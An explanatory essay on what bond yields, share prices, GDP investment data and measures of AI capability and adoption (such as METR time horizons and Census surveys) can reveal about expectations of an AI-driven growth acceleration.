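Suppose investors expect growth of 2% for the next five years, and then see a 20% chance that it jumps to 30%. Impatience is still 1% and risk aversion 1. The ten-year real yield follows from what a dollar in ten years is worth to people today:

1. Without a boom, incomes grow 22% over the ten years, so an extra dollar at the end is worth 82 cents. Ten years of impatience reduce that to 74.3 cents.
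2. With a boom, incomes grow to 4.1 times their present level. An extra dollar is then worth 24.4 cents, or 22.1 cents after impatience.
3. A bond that pays one dollar in either case is worth 0.8 × 74.3 + 0.2 × 22.1 = 63.8 cents today.
4. A bond that costs 63.8 cents and pays a dollar in ten years yields 4.6% a year. With no chance of a boom, it would cost 74.3 cents and yield 3.0%.

If the boom were certain, the yield would be 16.3%. The simple average of 3.0% and 16.3%, weighted 80 to 20, is 5.7%, which is 1.1 points more than the actual yield. The actual yield is lower because investors average the bond's value across the two cases, and a 20% chance of a boom cannot remove more than 20% of that value, however large the boom is. Even if the boom made an extra dollar worthless, the bond would still be worth 59.4 cents and yield 5.3%. A 20% chance of extinction within the decade would have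 the same effect, so we cannot tell from a yield in this range whether investors have a boom or extinction in mind.

| Chance of the boom | Ten-year real yield | Simple average of the two yields |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 9.7% |
| 100% | 16.3% | 16.3% |

Forward rates are a better place to look for signs of a boom within the decade than the thirty-year yield. In the 20% case, the five-year yield doesn't change, because nothing happens until year five. The thirty-year yield rises only from 3.0% to 3.8%, because the loss of about a fifth of the bond's value is spread over thirty years. The forward rate, the rate implied today for lending between year five and year ten, rises from 3.0% to 6.2%.

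The milder acceleration is a certain and lasting rise in growth of one percentage point. If risk aversion is 1, it would raise real yields at every maturity by one percentage point.

### Evidence from 89 countries

Economists had found only a weak link between growth and real interest rates, and some had found a negative one. Chow and colleagues blame part of this on measurement. To estimate real rates, most earlier researchers took ordinary bond yields and subtracted an estimate based on past inflation, although investors care about future inflation. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds where they existed. For a larger sample of 89 countries, they subtracted professional forecasters' ten-year inflation forecasts from ten-year bond yields. They also adjusted for the risk of default.

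They then compared changes in these real rates with changes in the same forecasters' expectations of growth over ten years. They estimated that a one-point rise in expected growth went with a rise in real rates of 0.2 to 1 point, averaging 0.53 points. But changes in expected growth explained only between 1% and 10% of the variation in real rates, depending on the regression, so other things move interest rates much more.

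The changes in expected growth in this sample were also tiny compared with those transformative AI might cause. To keep out extreme values, Chow and colleagues dropped cases where expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between consecutive surveys, though they say the results mostly hold with those cases included. A jump from 2% to 30% is more than 50 times as large as any change they kept. The data support the idea that higher expected growth raises real rates, but we can't use them to estimate how much rates would rise in a growth explosion.

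In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real rates also tended to precede fast growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Based on that pattern, the US ten-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 implied growth of about 2.6% a year over the following decade. Chow and colleagues caution against taking this estimate literally, and the US data start in 1999, so they cover only two separate decades. The US Treasury first issued inflation-protected bonds (TIPS) in 1997, so nobody can check whether their yields would have revealed the 1995 acceleration before Greenspan noticed it.

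The evidence offered for the effect of extinction risk comes from studies of individuals. People in Malawi who gained access to AIDS treatment, and so could expect to live longer, saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the mechanism, but they don't show its effect on interest rates, which don't change when one person expects to die young.

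The paper's June 2026 update keeps the argument and again finds that real rates are higher in countries with higher expected and actual growth.

### Bond yields around model releases

The theory predicts that good news about AI will raise long-term yields. Andrews and Farboodi tested this on days when investors plausibly learned something new, and found that yields fell. The first version of their paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), covered releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. In the version published that year by the National Bureau of Economic Research, they reported that yields on long-term Treasury bonds, TIPS and corporate bonds dropped around these releases and stayed lower for weeks. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) calculates that the drops together left long-term Treasury yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have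 been, when the average yield was about 4.25%.

A result from two years of data could easily be a coincidence, so the July 2026 update of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) is a useful check. It covers 30 model release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025, more than half of them in 2025, after the first sample ended. Andrews and Farboodi tracked yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after, partly because outside testers often had access to a model before the public did. On average, Treasury yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, mostly in the two or three weeks before the release.

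To see whether chance could explain this, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates and counted how often yields moved as much around those dates. They also split the releases by whether the forecast date for general AI on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, moved closer (17 releases) or further away (13 releases). A closer date suggests that progress was faster than expected. The table gives the probability of such large yield changes if the releases had no effect, corrected for testing many maturities at once.

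| Releases and test | 15 trading days each side | 30 trading days each side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All, shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" releases, random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| "Faster" releases, shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" releases, random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |

The "shifted yields" test keeps the real release dates and moves the yield data forward or backward in time. It assumes less about how companies choose release dates, but it needs later data for comparison, so it leaves out releases after early July 2025.

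The result mostly held. The fall is clearest for maturities of five years and more, it is concentrated around good news about AI, and for the "faster" releases it has the same direction in each of the three years. It also holds when any single release is left out, including GPT-4's, which came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. But with the wider window, the evidence is weak unless the sample is limited to the "faster" releases. The windows also overlap heavily. Thirty windows of 61 trading days total 1,830 days, but the period had only about 800, so the method has to divide the same yield changes among several releases.

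Björkegren's study raises a different doubt. He added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the effect across all releases was close to zero. Investors may expect open and closed AI to affect the economy differently, but the technology is so similar that it is hard to see why yields would move in opposite directions. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast closer and those that moved it further away, which conflicts with the July 2026 results. However, Andrews and Farboodi report similar findings when they add Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open.

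Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, used three-day windows around 26 AI releases, which reduces the chance that other news gets mixed in. They estimated the neutral rate from TIPS prices, defining it as the average short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. Across all the windows, each of their four estimates fell by a total of between 0.23 and 0.35 percentage points. The forward TIPS yield for the same five years fell by about 0.63 points, so lower expected short-term rates explain only part of that fall. The rest came from a smaller premium for the risk and inconvenience of holding long-term bonds, and that premium has no direct connection with growth.

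The neutral-rate estimates fell by 0.28 points on average around AI releases and by 0.23 points around Fed meetings, so a fall of this size is not unusual. But when Andrews and Farboodi drew their random dates from Fed meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions, the fall around "faster" releases still stood out at long maturities.

If AI news does lower yields, the simple formula gives a strange explanation. With risk aversion of 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release reduced expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of probability. Investors would have had to either become much more pessimistic about growth because AI was getting better, or start in 2022 with a yearly chance of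 at least 2.9% for an extreme outcome. That chance alone would have added 2.9 points to real rates, yet the ten-year real rate at the end of 2022 was only 1.6%. Andrews and Farboodi also find these magnitudes surprising and turn to models in which good news about AI can lower yields.

### How AI could lower interest rates

The formula treats everyone as one person with average income, but the people who gain from AI may not be the people whose saving sets the safe interest rate. Suppose most savers own bonds and bank deposits but few shares, and they expect AI to cut their pay by 2% a year while shareholders' gains lift total growth to 11%. With impatience of 1% and risk aversion of 1, the formula gives these savers a real rate of 1% − 2% = −1%. They are willing to lend at a negative rate because they expect to become poorer. Shareholders could borrow from them and push the rate back up,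 so the rate stays low only if something keeps shareholders from borrowing enough, such as limits on credit or the riskiness of their own wealth.

According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Caleb Maresca of New York University has built a full model in which the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero in the main scenarios, even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. The effect on yields is negative but small at every maturity, even when AI spreads very quickly. In his model, a policymaker watching the bond market would therefore see almost no sign of the rise in growth.

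Andrews and Farboodi discuss two other explanations. In a model by Ricardo Caballero, an AI boom mostly enriches people who save a large share of their wealth, and their extra savings push interest rates down. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. If that were the main cause, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen when AI models came out, but Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that it did.

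New products could also keep rates down. A rich person in 1900 could not buy antibiotics or a flight to another continent at any price. If AI leads to cures and products that people can't buy today, a dollar may be worth more to them in 20 years than it is now, even if they are much richer by then. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes this kind of objection. Chow and colleagues accept that the prospect of a boom might then not raise rates at all, though the prospect of extinction still would. They say the same would be true if people cared only about how much they consume relative to others, because a boom that lifted everyone equally would leave an extra dollar as valuable as before.

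Competition for a stake in the future economy could reverse some of these effects. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), an earlier paper by the same economist, models an economy in which AI takes over all human work and each household's share of the AI labor depends on its wealth when that happens. Households therefore race to accumulate capital beforehand. Bonds don't give them a claim on AI labor, so bonds have to pay much more interest to compete with capital. Because every household saves more, none gets ahead of the others.

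Maresca took the likely arrival dates from two sets of forecasts, one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from Metaculus, and assumed growth of 30% a year afterward. These are the real interest rates in the first year:

| | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's dates, no race | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Cotra's dates, shares proportional to wealth | 9.9% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus dates, no race | 3.1% | 5.7% |
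| Metaculus dates, shares proportional to wealth | 16.3% | 12.5% |

In the model with a race, households begin by saving about 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. No real economy saves that much, so the size of the effect is not credible, though a weaker version of the motive could be. The two models, written by one economist about a year apart, predict opposite effects. Whether rates rise or fall depends on who will own the gains from AI and which assets people can buy to get a share of them, and economists don't yet know either.

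### Debt, data centers and oil

Real interest rates have risen. Christensen and Rudebusch's market-based estimates of the neutral rate rose by about 1.2 percentage points on average between their lows in 2020 or 2021 and September 2025. Forecasters' and Fed officials' estimates rose too. Most of the increase in the market-based estimates came between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022.

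Growing public debt is an obvious possible cause of the rise in the neutral rate. Christensen and Rudebusch listed 52 dates with news about the federal budget, such as cost estimates, surprise deals and election results. Changes around those dates account for about a fifth of the rise, and the true share may be smaller because they chose the dates generously. The rate fell on net around AI releases and Fed meetings. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle and suggest looking at global causes, such as geopolitical tension and countries putting less of their savings into Western assets. Their method would also miss news that reaches investors gradually, through company earnings or everyday use of AI, and news about AI seems quite likely to spread this way.

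Borrowing to build AI raises interest rates just as much whether or not AI later raises growth. Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh, "Driving Up Long-Term Rates"* reported in May 2026 that big technology companies had issued more than $300 billion of bonds. The Dallas Fed estimated that this borrowing affects the market about as much as increasing the supply of long-term Treasury bonds by over 10%. A Reuters columnist cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment will reach $7.6 trillion over five years, and argued that the AI boom and higher borrowing costs are closely linked. He also blamed the oil shock from the Iran war for some of that month's turmoil in bond markets.

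Fed officials also disagree about whether AI will push interest rates up or down. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a Fed governor, who said in February 2026 that AI would raise investment and reduce saving, and that he had already raised his estimate of the neutral rate modestly because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, now the Fed's chairman, and Stephen Miran, then a governor, argued that AI lowers costs and inflation and so leaves room for lower rates. Their argument is mainly about how fast the economy can grow before inflation rises, so both sides could be right over different periods. Investors who expect an AI boom may therefore also expect the Fed to hold short-term rates down for a while, which would hide part of the signal at shorter maturities.

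### What a real yield of 2.75% implies

The US thirty-year real interest rate was 2.75% on March 31, 2026, Basil Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He called that the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the normal historical range. Assuming impatience of 1% and risk aversion of 1, that rate implies unremarkable expected growth of 1.75% a year.

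In Maresca's table, the rows without a race are essentially Chow and colleagues' model with no extinction risk. They imply a thirty-year real rate of 5.7% if people believe the Metaculus forecast and 7.2% if they believe the Cotra forecast. The actual rate is less than half of the lower figure and barely above a third of the higher one. Either bond investors did not share those forecasts, or the model leaves out something important.

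The thirty-year yield is consistent with investors seeing a substantial chance of transformation at some point. If the thirty-year rate would have been 1.75% without AI, AI would explain a full percentage point of it. In the simple model, that would require a chance of about 25% that a bondholder's dollar ends up worthless, through extinction or extreme abundance. Forward rates leave less room for a boom starting in five years. If AI explained a one-point rise in the rate for five to ten years ahead, roughly the recent increase in the neutral rate, the chance of 30% growth starting in five years would be only about 7%. These figures assume that AI caused the whole increase, and the timing of the increase suggests that it didn't.

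Halperin similarly thinks interest rates show that markets don't confidently expect growth of 30%, or even 10%, in the near future. But he says it would be hard to tell from rates whether markets expect 5% growth, although that would be an astonishing rate for the United States. The one-point acceleration would be even harder to detect, because the cross-country estimates imply that it would raise real rates by about half a point. That is less than half the size of an increase that economists have not been able to explain.

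Investors may also be wrong. When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a January 2023 forum post, they said low rates meant either that transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or that markets were badly underestimating it. They relied on markets' general record of pooling information. That record is good for questions that traders face often, but no bond trader has ever had to price a fifteenfold rise in growth or human extinction. Traders also have less incentive than usual to correct a mistake. A trader who expects extinction can profit only if other investors come to agree with her while there is still time to spend the money, and one who expects abundance would receive most of her profit when she no longer needs it.

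Low real yields are therefore weak evidence that no boom is coming. A very large rise would be more informative, at least about what investors believe. In the example above, a 20% chance of a boom raised the forward rate by about three percentage points. Estimates surveyed by Christensen and Rudebusch suggest that a lasting increase in the deficit of 1% of GDP raises long-term real yields by 0.01 to 0.06 points, so matching that rise would take a deficit increase of at least 50% of GDP. With an older estimate of about 0.25 points, it would still take 12% of GDP. If forward real rates rose by three points and stayed there for months, with no such change in the budget and no sign that investors feared a default, expectations of AI would be one of the few explanations left, though investors could be wrong then, as they could be now.

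## What do share prices and investment add?

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's profits for as long as the company lasts, whereas a bond pays a fixed sum whoever ends up owning the AI economy. Share prices therefore depend on the profits investors expect, including the returns on intangible investment such as staff training. The national accounts record most intangible investment only as a cost.

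The simplest formula for the value of a share is:

share price = next year's payout ÷ (required return − growth of payouts)

The required return on a share is the safe interest rate plus a premium for risk. If a share will pay $4 next year, its payouts will grow 3% a year forever, and its required return is 7%, it is worth $4 ÷ (0.07 − 0.03) = $100. If investors learn that payouts will grow 4% a year instead, the new price depends on how much the required return rises.

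| Required return after the news | Share price |
|---|---|
| 7% | $133 |
| 7.5% | $114 |
| 8% | $100 |
| 9% | $80 |

In the simple model of interest rates, each extra point of growth raises the safe rate by one point if risk aversion is 1, and by two points if it is 2. On news of a boom, share prices would stay flat in the first case and fall in the second. The cross-country estimate is that the safe rate rises by only about half a point, which implies a 14% rise in share prices. Shares in a single industry can rise much more than that because investors may expect the industry to take profits from others, so such a rise needn't mean faster growth for the economy.

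### Did share prices lead productivity?

Beaudry and Portier (2004), in *Stock Prices, News and Economic Fluctuations*, tested whether share prices move before productivity does, using US data from 1948 to 2000. They isolated the part of each quarter's unexpected movement in the S&P 500 that had no connection with total factor productivity in that quarter, and compared it with the shocks behind lasting changes in productivity. The two should be unrelated if new technology raises productivity as soon as anyone hears of it. Their correlation was 0.97, which suggests that investors hear about lasting productivity gains before the gains arrive.

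How far share prices lead productivity depends on whether economists remove the temporary productivity gain that comes from working staff and machines harder in a boom. When Beaudry and Portier removed it, productivity did not start to rise until three or four years after share prices did. In the published version, Beaudry and Portier (2006) also report that consumption, investment and hours worked rise in the meantime. They later found a similar sequence in Japan and in the US industries that make equipment.

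A lead of three or four years would be very valuable, because the statistical methods economists applied to productivity data detected the 1990s acceleration only three to five years after it began. But other economists have disputed the evidence on two points.

Kurmann and Mertens (2013), in *Stock Prices, News, and Economic Fluctuations*, examined Beaudry and Portier's larger models, which add consumption and either hours or investment. To find a unique answer, Beaudry and Portier assumed that one other kind of disturbance had no lasting effect on productivity or consumption. But their models also assumed that productivity and consumption follow the same long-run trend, so the consumption assumption repeated the productivity one, and infinitely many answers fitted the data. They published the one their software returned. When Kurmann and Mertens gave the two series separate trends, the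 supposed good news lowered productivity for ten years or more. The two-variable result does not have this problem, though Kurmann and Mertens warn that such small models are often inaccurate.

The second problem is that the productivity data get revised substantially. Kurmann and Sims (2019), in *Revisions in Utilization-Adjusted TFP and Robust Identification of News Shocks*, compared versions of the standard productivity series that corrects for how hard firms use their workers and machines. Growth rates for the same quarters between 1947 and 2007 had a correlation of only 0.56 between the 2007 and May 2014 versions, largely because the method for estimating that correction had changed. Kurmann and Sims then tried a method that relies only on long-run movements. Productivity still didn't respond significantly for several quarters and then grew for years, while asset prices reacted at once.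 However, *Jointly Estimating Macroeconomic News and Surprise Shocks* reports that their method is biased too. Taken together, I think these papers give fairly good evidence that asset prices lead productivity, but the three-year estimate of that lead isn't reliable.

Share prices move for many other reasons. Beaudry and Portier cite Robert Shiller's finding that prices swing more than later dividends justify. So even if lasting productivity gains usually follow a rise in share prices, they may not follow a particular rise.

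In the 1990s, share prices gave little advance warning that productivity growth would accelerate. The S&P 500 ended 1994 slightly lower than it began, then rose by about a third in 1995, roughly when the productivity trend changed. That was still three years before the official figures showed the acceleration clearly. Greenspan was willing to infer productivity from profits but distrusted share prices as a signal. In December 1996 he asked publicly how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed them too high.

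### Finding hidden capital

The economists who named the productivity J-curve use the level of share prices to estimate how much investment the accounts miss. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, proceed in four steps:

1. They compare the market value of US public companies with the assets on their books, using more than 260,000 annual observations since 1962. An extra $1 of ordinary assets goes with about $1 of market value. An extra $1 of accumulated research and development goes with between $1.50 and $2.80, depending on what else they control for.
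2. They treat the excess as hidden capital, such as know-how and better processes. If $1 of research goes with $2 of market value, it comes with $1 of hidden capital.
3. They assume that companies build hidden capital in proportion to the investment that statisticians do measure.
4. They add the hidden investment to output, and the hidden capital to inputs, and recalculate total factor productivity.

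With some simplifying assumptions, the correction comes to this, where h is hidden investment as a share of true output:

corrected growth = (1 − h) × measured growth + h × (growth of hidden investment − growth of capital)

Suppose h is 5%, measured productivity grows 1%, hidden investment grows 20% and capital grows 4%. Corrected growth is then 0.95 + 0.80 = 1.75%. If hidden investment growth slows to 4%, corrected growth falls to 0.95%, slightly below the measured 1%. The correction is therefore largest during a buildout, when policymakers would most want it.

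For computers and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no company-level data of this kind. They assumed $10 of market value for each $1 of investment, based mainly on an earlier study that estimated about $12 with a standard error of $4. These are their results for annual growth in total factor productivity:

| | Measured | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 1.63% | 2.20% |
| 2005–2017 | 0.40% | 0.71% |

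By the end of 2017, the corrected level of productivity was 15.9% above the official one. Most of the gap came from software. Research spending added little because it had grown so steadily that its hidden outputs and inputs nearly canceled out. In the late 1990s, official figures missed as much as 1.25 percentage points of growth a year from software alone, more than the 0.8-point acceleration that economists were trying to detect. The correction makes the productivity slowdown after 2004 larger, 1.49 points instead of 1.23, so it doesn't explain why productivity slowed.

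Even if investors price companies correctly, the excess value may not be capital, because a company with little competition is also worth more than its assets. A bubble can also raise a company's market value above the value of its assets. The estimates for research and development varied a lot from year to year, as they would if investors' moods affected them.

The multiplier of 10 gives absurd results for AI data centers. If spending on AI equipment rose by $300 billion in a year, the multiplier would imply $2.7 trillion of additional hidden investment, more than 8% of US GDP. In the 1990s, the companies that bought computers also reorganized around them. Today, cloud companies buy most of the chips and rent them out, so any reorganization happens at their customers. Analysts looking for hidden AI capital should therefore look at the market values of companies that use AI, and they will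 need a new estimate of the multiplier.

### Computers inside firms

Studies of individual firms detected the benefits of computers without relying on investors. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Paradox Lost?* reported a return of nearly 50% on computer capital after depreciation. Before depreciation, each extra dollar of computer capital was associated with 81 cents more output a year. If each dollar of computers came with $9 of training and reorganization, the 81 cents was a return on $10, or about 8%.

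Brynjolfsson and Hitt suggest that one reason the aggregate figures missed these gains is that the deflator can fail to capture better or more varied products. A firm that uses computers to offer such products sells more than its rivals, so a comparison of firms can still detect the benefit. In *Beyond Computation* they concluded that the link between computers and productivity had emerged well before the surge in the national statistics. The surge came later partly because firms had few computers at first, as the FOMC history showed, so an early comparison of firms can show that a technology works but not when it will affect the whole economy.

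Someone who had looked for the same gains in excess share returns, meaning returns above those of similarly risky shares, would probably not have found them. Excess returns measure surprises about profit, so a productive investment doesn't produce them if everyone expected its gains. Suppose a company worth $100 announces a computer system that investors think is worth $20 more than it costs. The shares rise to $120 that day, and later buyers earn an ordinary return on $120. A researcher who compares the later returns of heavy and light computer users finds no difference, even if the system works as planned. If every rival installs the same system, competition may pass the savings to customers, in which case the share price won't rise even on the day of the announcement.

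### The buildout and GDP

AI investment in 2026 is large, but its share of GDP is hard to measure because the main GDP categories mix AI equipment with other computers, software and buildings. The Goldman Sachs forecast of $7.6 trillion over five years averages about $1.5 trillion a year, or 4.6% of a US GDP of roughly $33 trillion. The share for 2026 is probably lower, since spending is still rising and some of it is abroad.

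Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reported from BEA's first estimate that business investment grew at a 12.7% annual rate in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Investment in computers and related equipment grew 37.4%, and investment in software grew 9.6%.

Much of that equipment comes from abroad, and GDP counts only what the country produces. When an American company imports a $40,000 processor, investment rises by $40,000. BEA (2026) then subtracts the same $40,000 as an import, so GDP doesn't change. Analysts at the firm Euler, quoted in Kommersant's *Imports of AI Equipment Lowered US GDP Growth in the Third Quarter* (2026), estimated that imports of such equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter growth. Chips, computers, components and telecommunications equipment made up 28% of all US imports. The subtraction only cancels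 equipment already counted as investment, so the Russian newspaper misread the accounts when it concluded that AI investment was holding growth back.

By a rough calculation, little of the buildout is left in GDP after imports are subtracted. Business investment is about 14% of GDP, so its 12.7% growth contributed about 1.8 points. Subtracting 1.5 points for imported equipment leaves about 0.3, compared with roughly 2.5 points from consumer spending, which is about two-thirds of GDP and grew 3.8%. The 0.3 could easily be too low, because some of the imports went into warehouses or to households, and BEA later added software and AI spending that its first estimate had missed. But even if the whole 0.9-point revision to GDP were AI spending, the direct contribution would be only a little over one point of the 4.3% growth that BEA now reports.

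Total purchases grew faster than production. In *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, Chinn (2026) reports that final sales to private domestic purchasers (consumer spending plus private fixed investment, including imported goods) grew 5.8%. He cites fourth-quarter forecasts of 2.9% growth in both that measure and GDP. Part of the third-quarter increase came from importers buying ahead of a 15% tariff on polysilicon products that was due on December 4.

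Chip designers' profits and orders for chips provide little evidence about productivity. They are evidence of what companies expect from AI, although the buyers have staked their own and their lenders' money on those expectations.

### The crash of 2000 and the fall of 2026

The dot-com crash was not proof that computers had failed. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. According to CSIS's *The Greenspan Lesson for the AI Race*, productivity growth still stayed above 2% a year through 2003 and averaged 3.15% from 1996 to 2003, which left the economy 14% larger than it would otherwise have been.

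Investors had misjudged how much profit the internet would produce and who would earn it. Seven technology companies now make up a third of the S&P 500's value. Three of them (Alphabet, Meta and Tesla) were not on the stock market in 2000, so an investor who was right about the internet could not have bought their shares then.

The crash is also hard to interpret because productivity growth slowed sharply after 2004, about four years after share prices began to fall. That is roughly the lag that Beaudry and Portier found. Investors may have anticipated the slowdown, or they may only have been correcting prices that were far too high, and one episode isn't enough to tell which.

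AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026. The main index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value in October and November, and the Nasdaq dropped 5.5% on November 5 alone. Reuters reported that investors worried about how companies would finance the buildout, whether it would be profitable, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. Less than three weeks after the November 5 drop, BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter growth.

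Very different changes in expectations could produce a fall of that size. Take the share from the first example, worth $100 with a required return of 7% and payouts growing 3%:

| What investors come to expect | New price |
|---|---|
| Every payout arrives four years later | $76 |
| Competition permanently takes a quarter of the payouts | $75 |
| The same payouts, with a required return of 8.3% | $75 |

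A four-year delay could also delay the productivity gains by four years. But if competition removes the profits, AI's customers benefit, and productivity may grow as fast as before, or faster if cheaper AI spreads more widely. Nervous lenders alone could cause the third case.

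## Which measures of AI use and ability move before output does?

Bond and share prices depend on what investors expect from AI, but economists can also measure what AI can do and how it is used. AI would raise output through a series of steps. Models become able to do a task, firms and workers start to use them, the models take over some of the work, and then jobs and prices adjust. The table lists measures in that order, with official productivity growth for comparison.

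| Step | Measure | Latest reading | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Length of software task that a model completes half the time | Up to 27 hours (November 2026) | Weeks after a model's release, or longer |
| Use by firms | Share of firms using AI | Just over 21% (second quarter of 2026) | Survey every two weeks |
| Use by workers | Share who used generative AI for work last week | 39.2% (second quarter of 2026) | About five weeks after the quarter |
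| Spending | Anthropic's revenue | $16.95 billion (third quarter of 2026) | About five weeks after the quarter |
| Work taken over | Share of work hours saved | 2.2% (second quarter of 2026) | About five weeks after the quarter |
| Jobs | Employment shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations | 19% (June 2026) | About six weeks after the month |
| Output | Productivity growth, annual rate | 3.6% (third quarter of 2026) | About five weeks after the quarter |

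Most of these measures come out no sooner than the official productivity figures. They can still give earlier warning, because ability and use have to rise before AI can raise output. But the measures furthest from output are also the worst predictors of how much it will rise.

### What models can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses ability as a time horizon: the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

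1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. It runs each model six times on every task.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on two-hour tasks on average, but not on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

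Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. METR had to add longer tasks to measure this because readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the old tasks. For example, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon in March was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

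Systematic errors in the human completion times affect the estimated length of the horizon more than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that such an error could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. When horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of progress.

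But equal growth in the time horizon doesn't always mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models are now well past 30 minutes, so this easier range can't explain their recent gains.

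A bigger problem for forecasting output is that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, and a computer can score the result. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, which is less than an experienced employee could do. Models also do worse where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the two strongest on its own index, real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it sets for employees, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

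Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work. He compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would trail the benchmark horizons by about a year and a half. Naam argues that they are growing more slowly, so the delay would be longer and still increasing.

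Time horizons also can't show when an economic acceleration begins. According to Cotra, they doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, and for most of that time few firms used the models. A policymaker who treated rapid growth in ability as a warning would have been on alert for all seven years. Time horizons are more useful for showing which work AI could soon do. AI research may be among the first kinds of work it can do, since Newsroom America reports that METR thinks AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

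### Which firms and workers use them

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to in the next six months. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17% to 20% of firms said they were using it, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Until November 17, 2025, the survey asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about any business function, so a furniture maker that uses AI only to write advertisements counts as a user. About 9% of firms used AI in the middle of 2025 under the old question, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports about 18% at the end of the year under the new one. The old measure had grown 68% in the year to September. At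 that pace it would have reached almost 12% by December, so the new wording probably explains about two-thirds of the apparent doubling. Poleg therefore charts the two wordings separately.

The wording of survey questions also confuses comparisons between countries. Surveys of workers find more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms have found the reverse. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the contradiction to the main European business survey asking about a broader range of uses, including marketing.

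The Census figure gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank with 100,000. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that the 18% of firms using AI between November 2025 and January 2026 accounted for 32% of employment. The employment-weighted figure is the better guide to output because large firms produce more.

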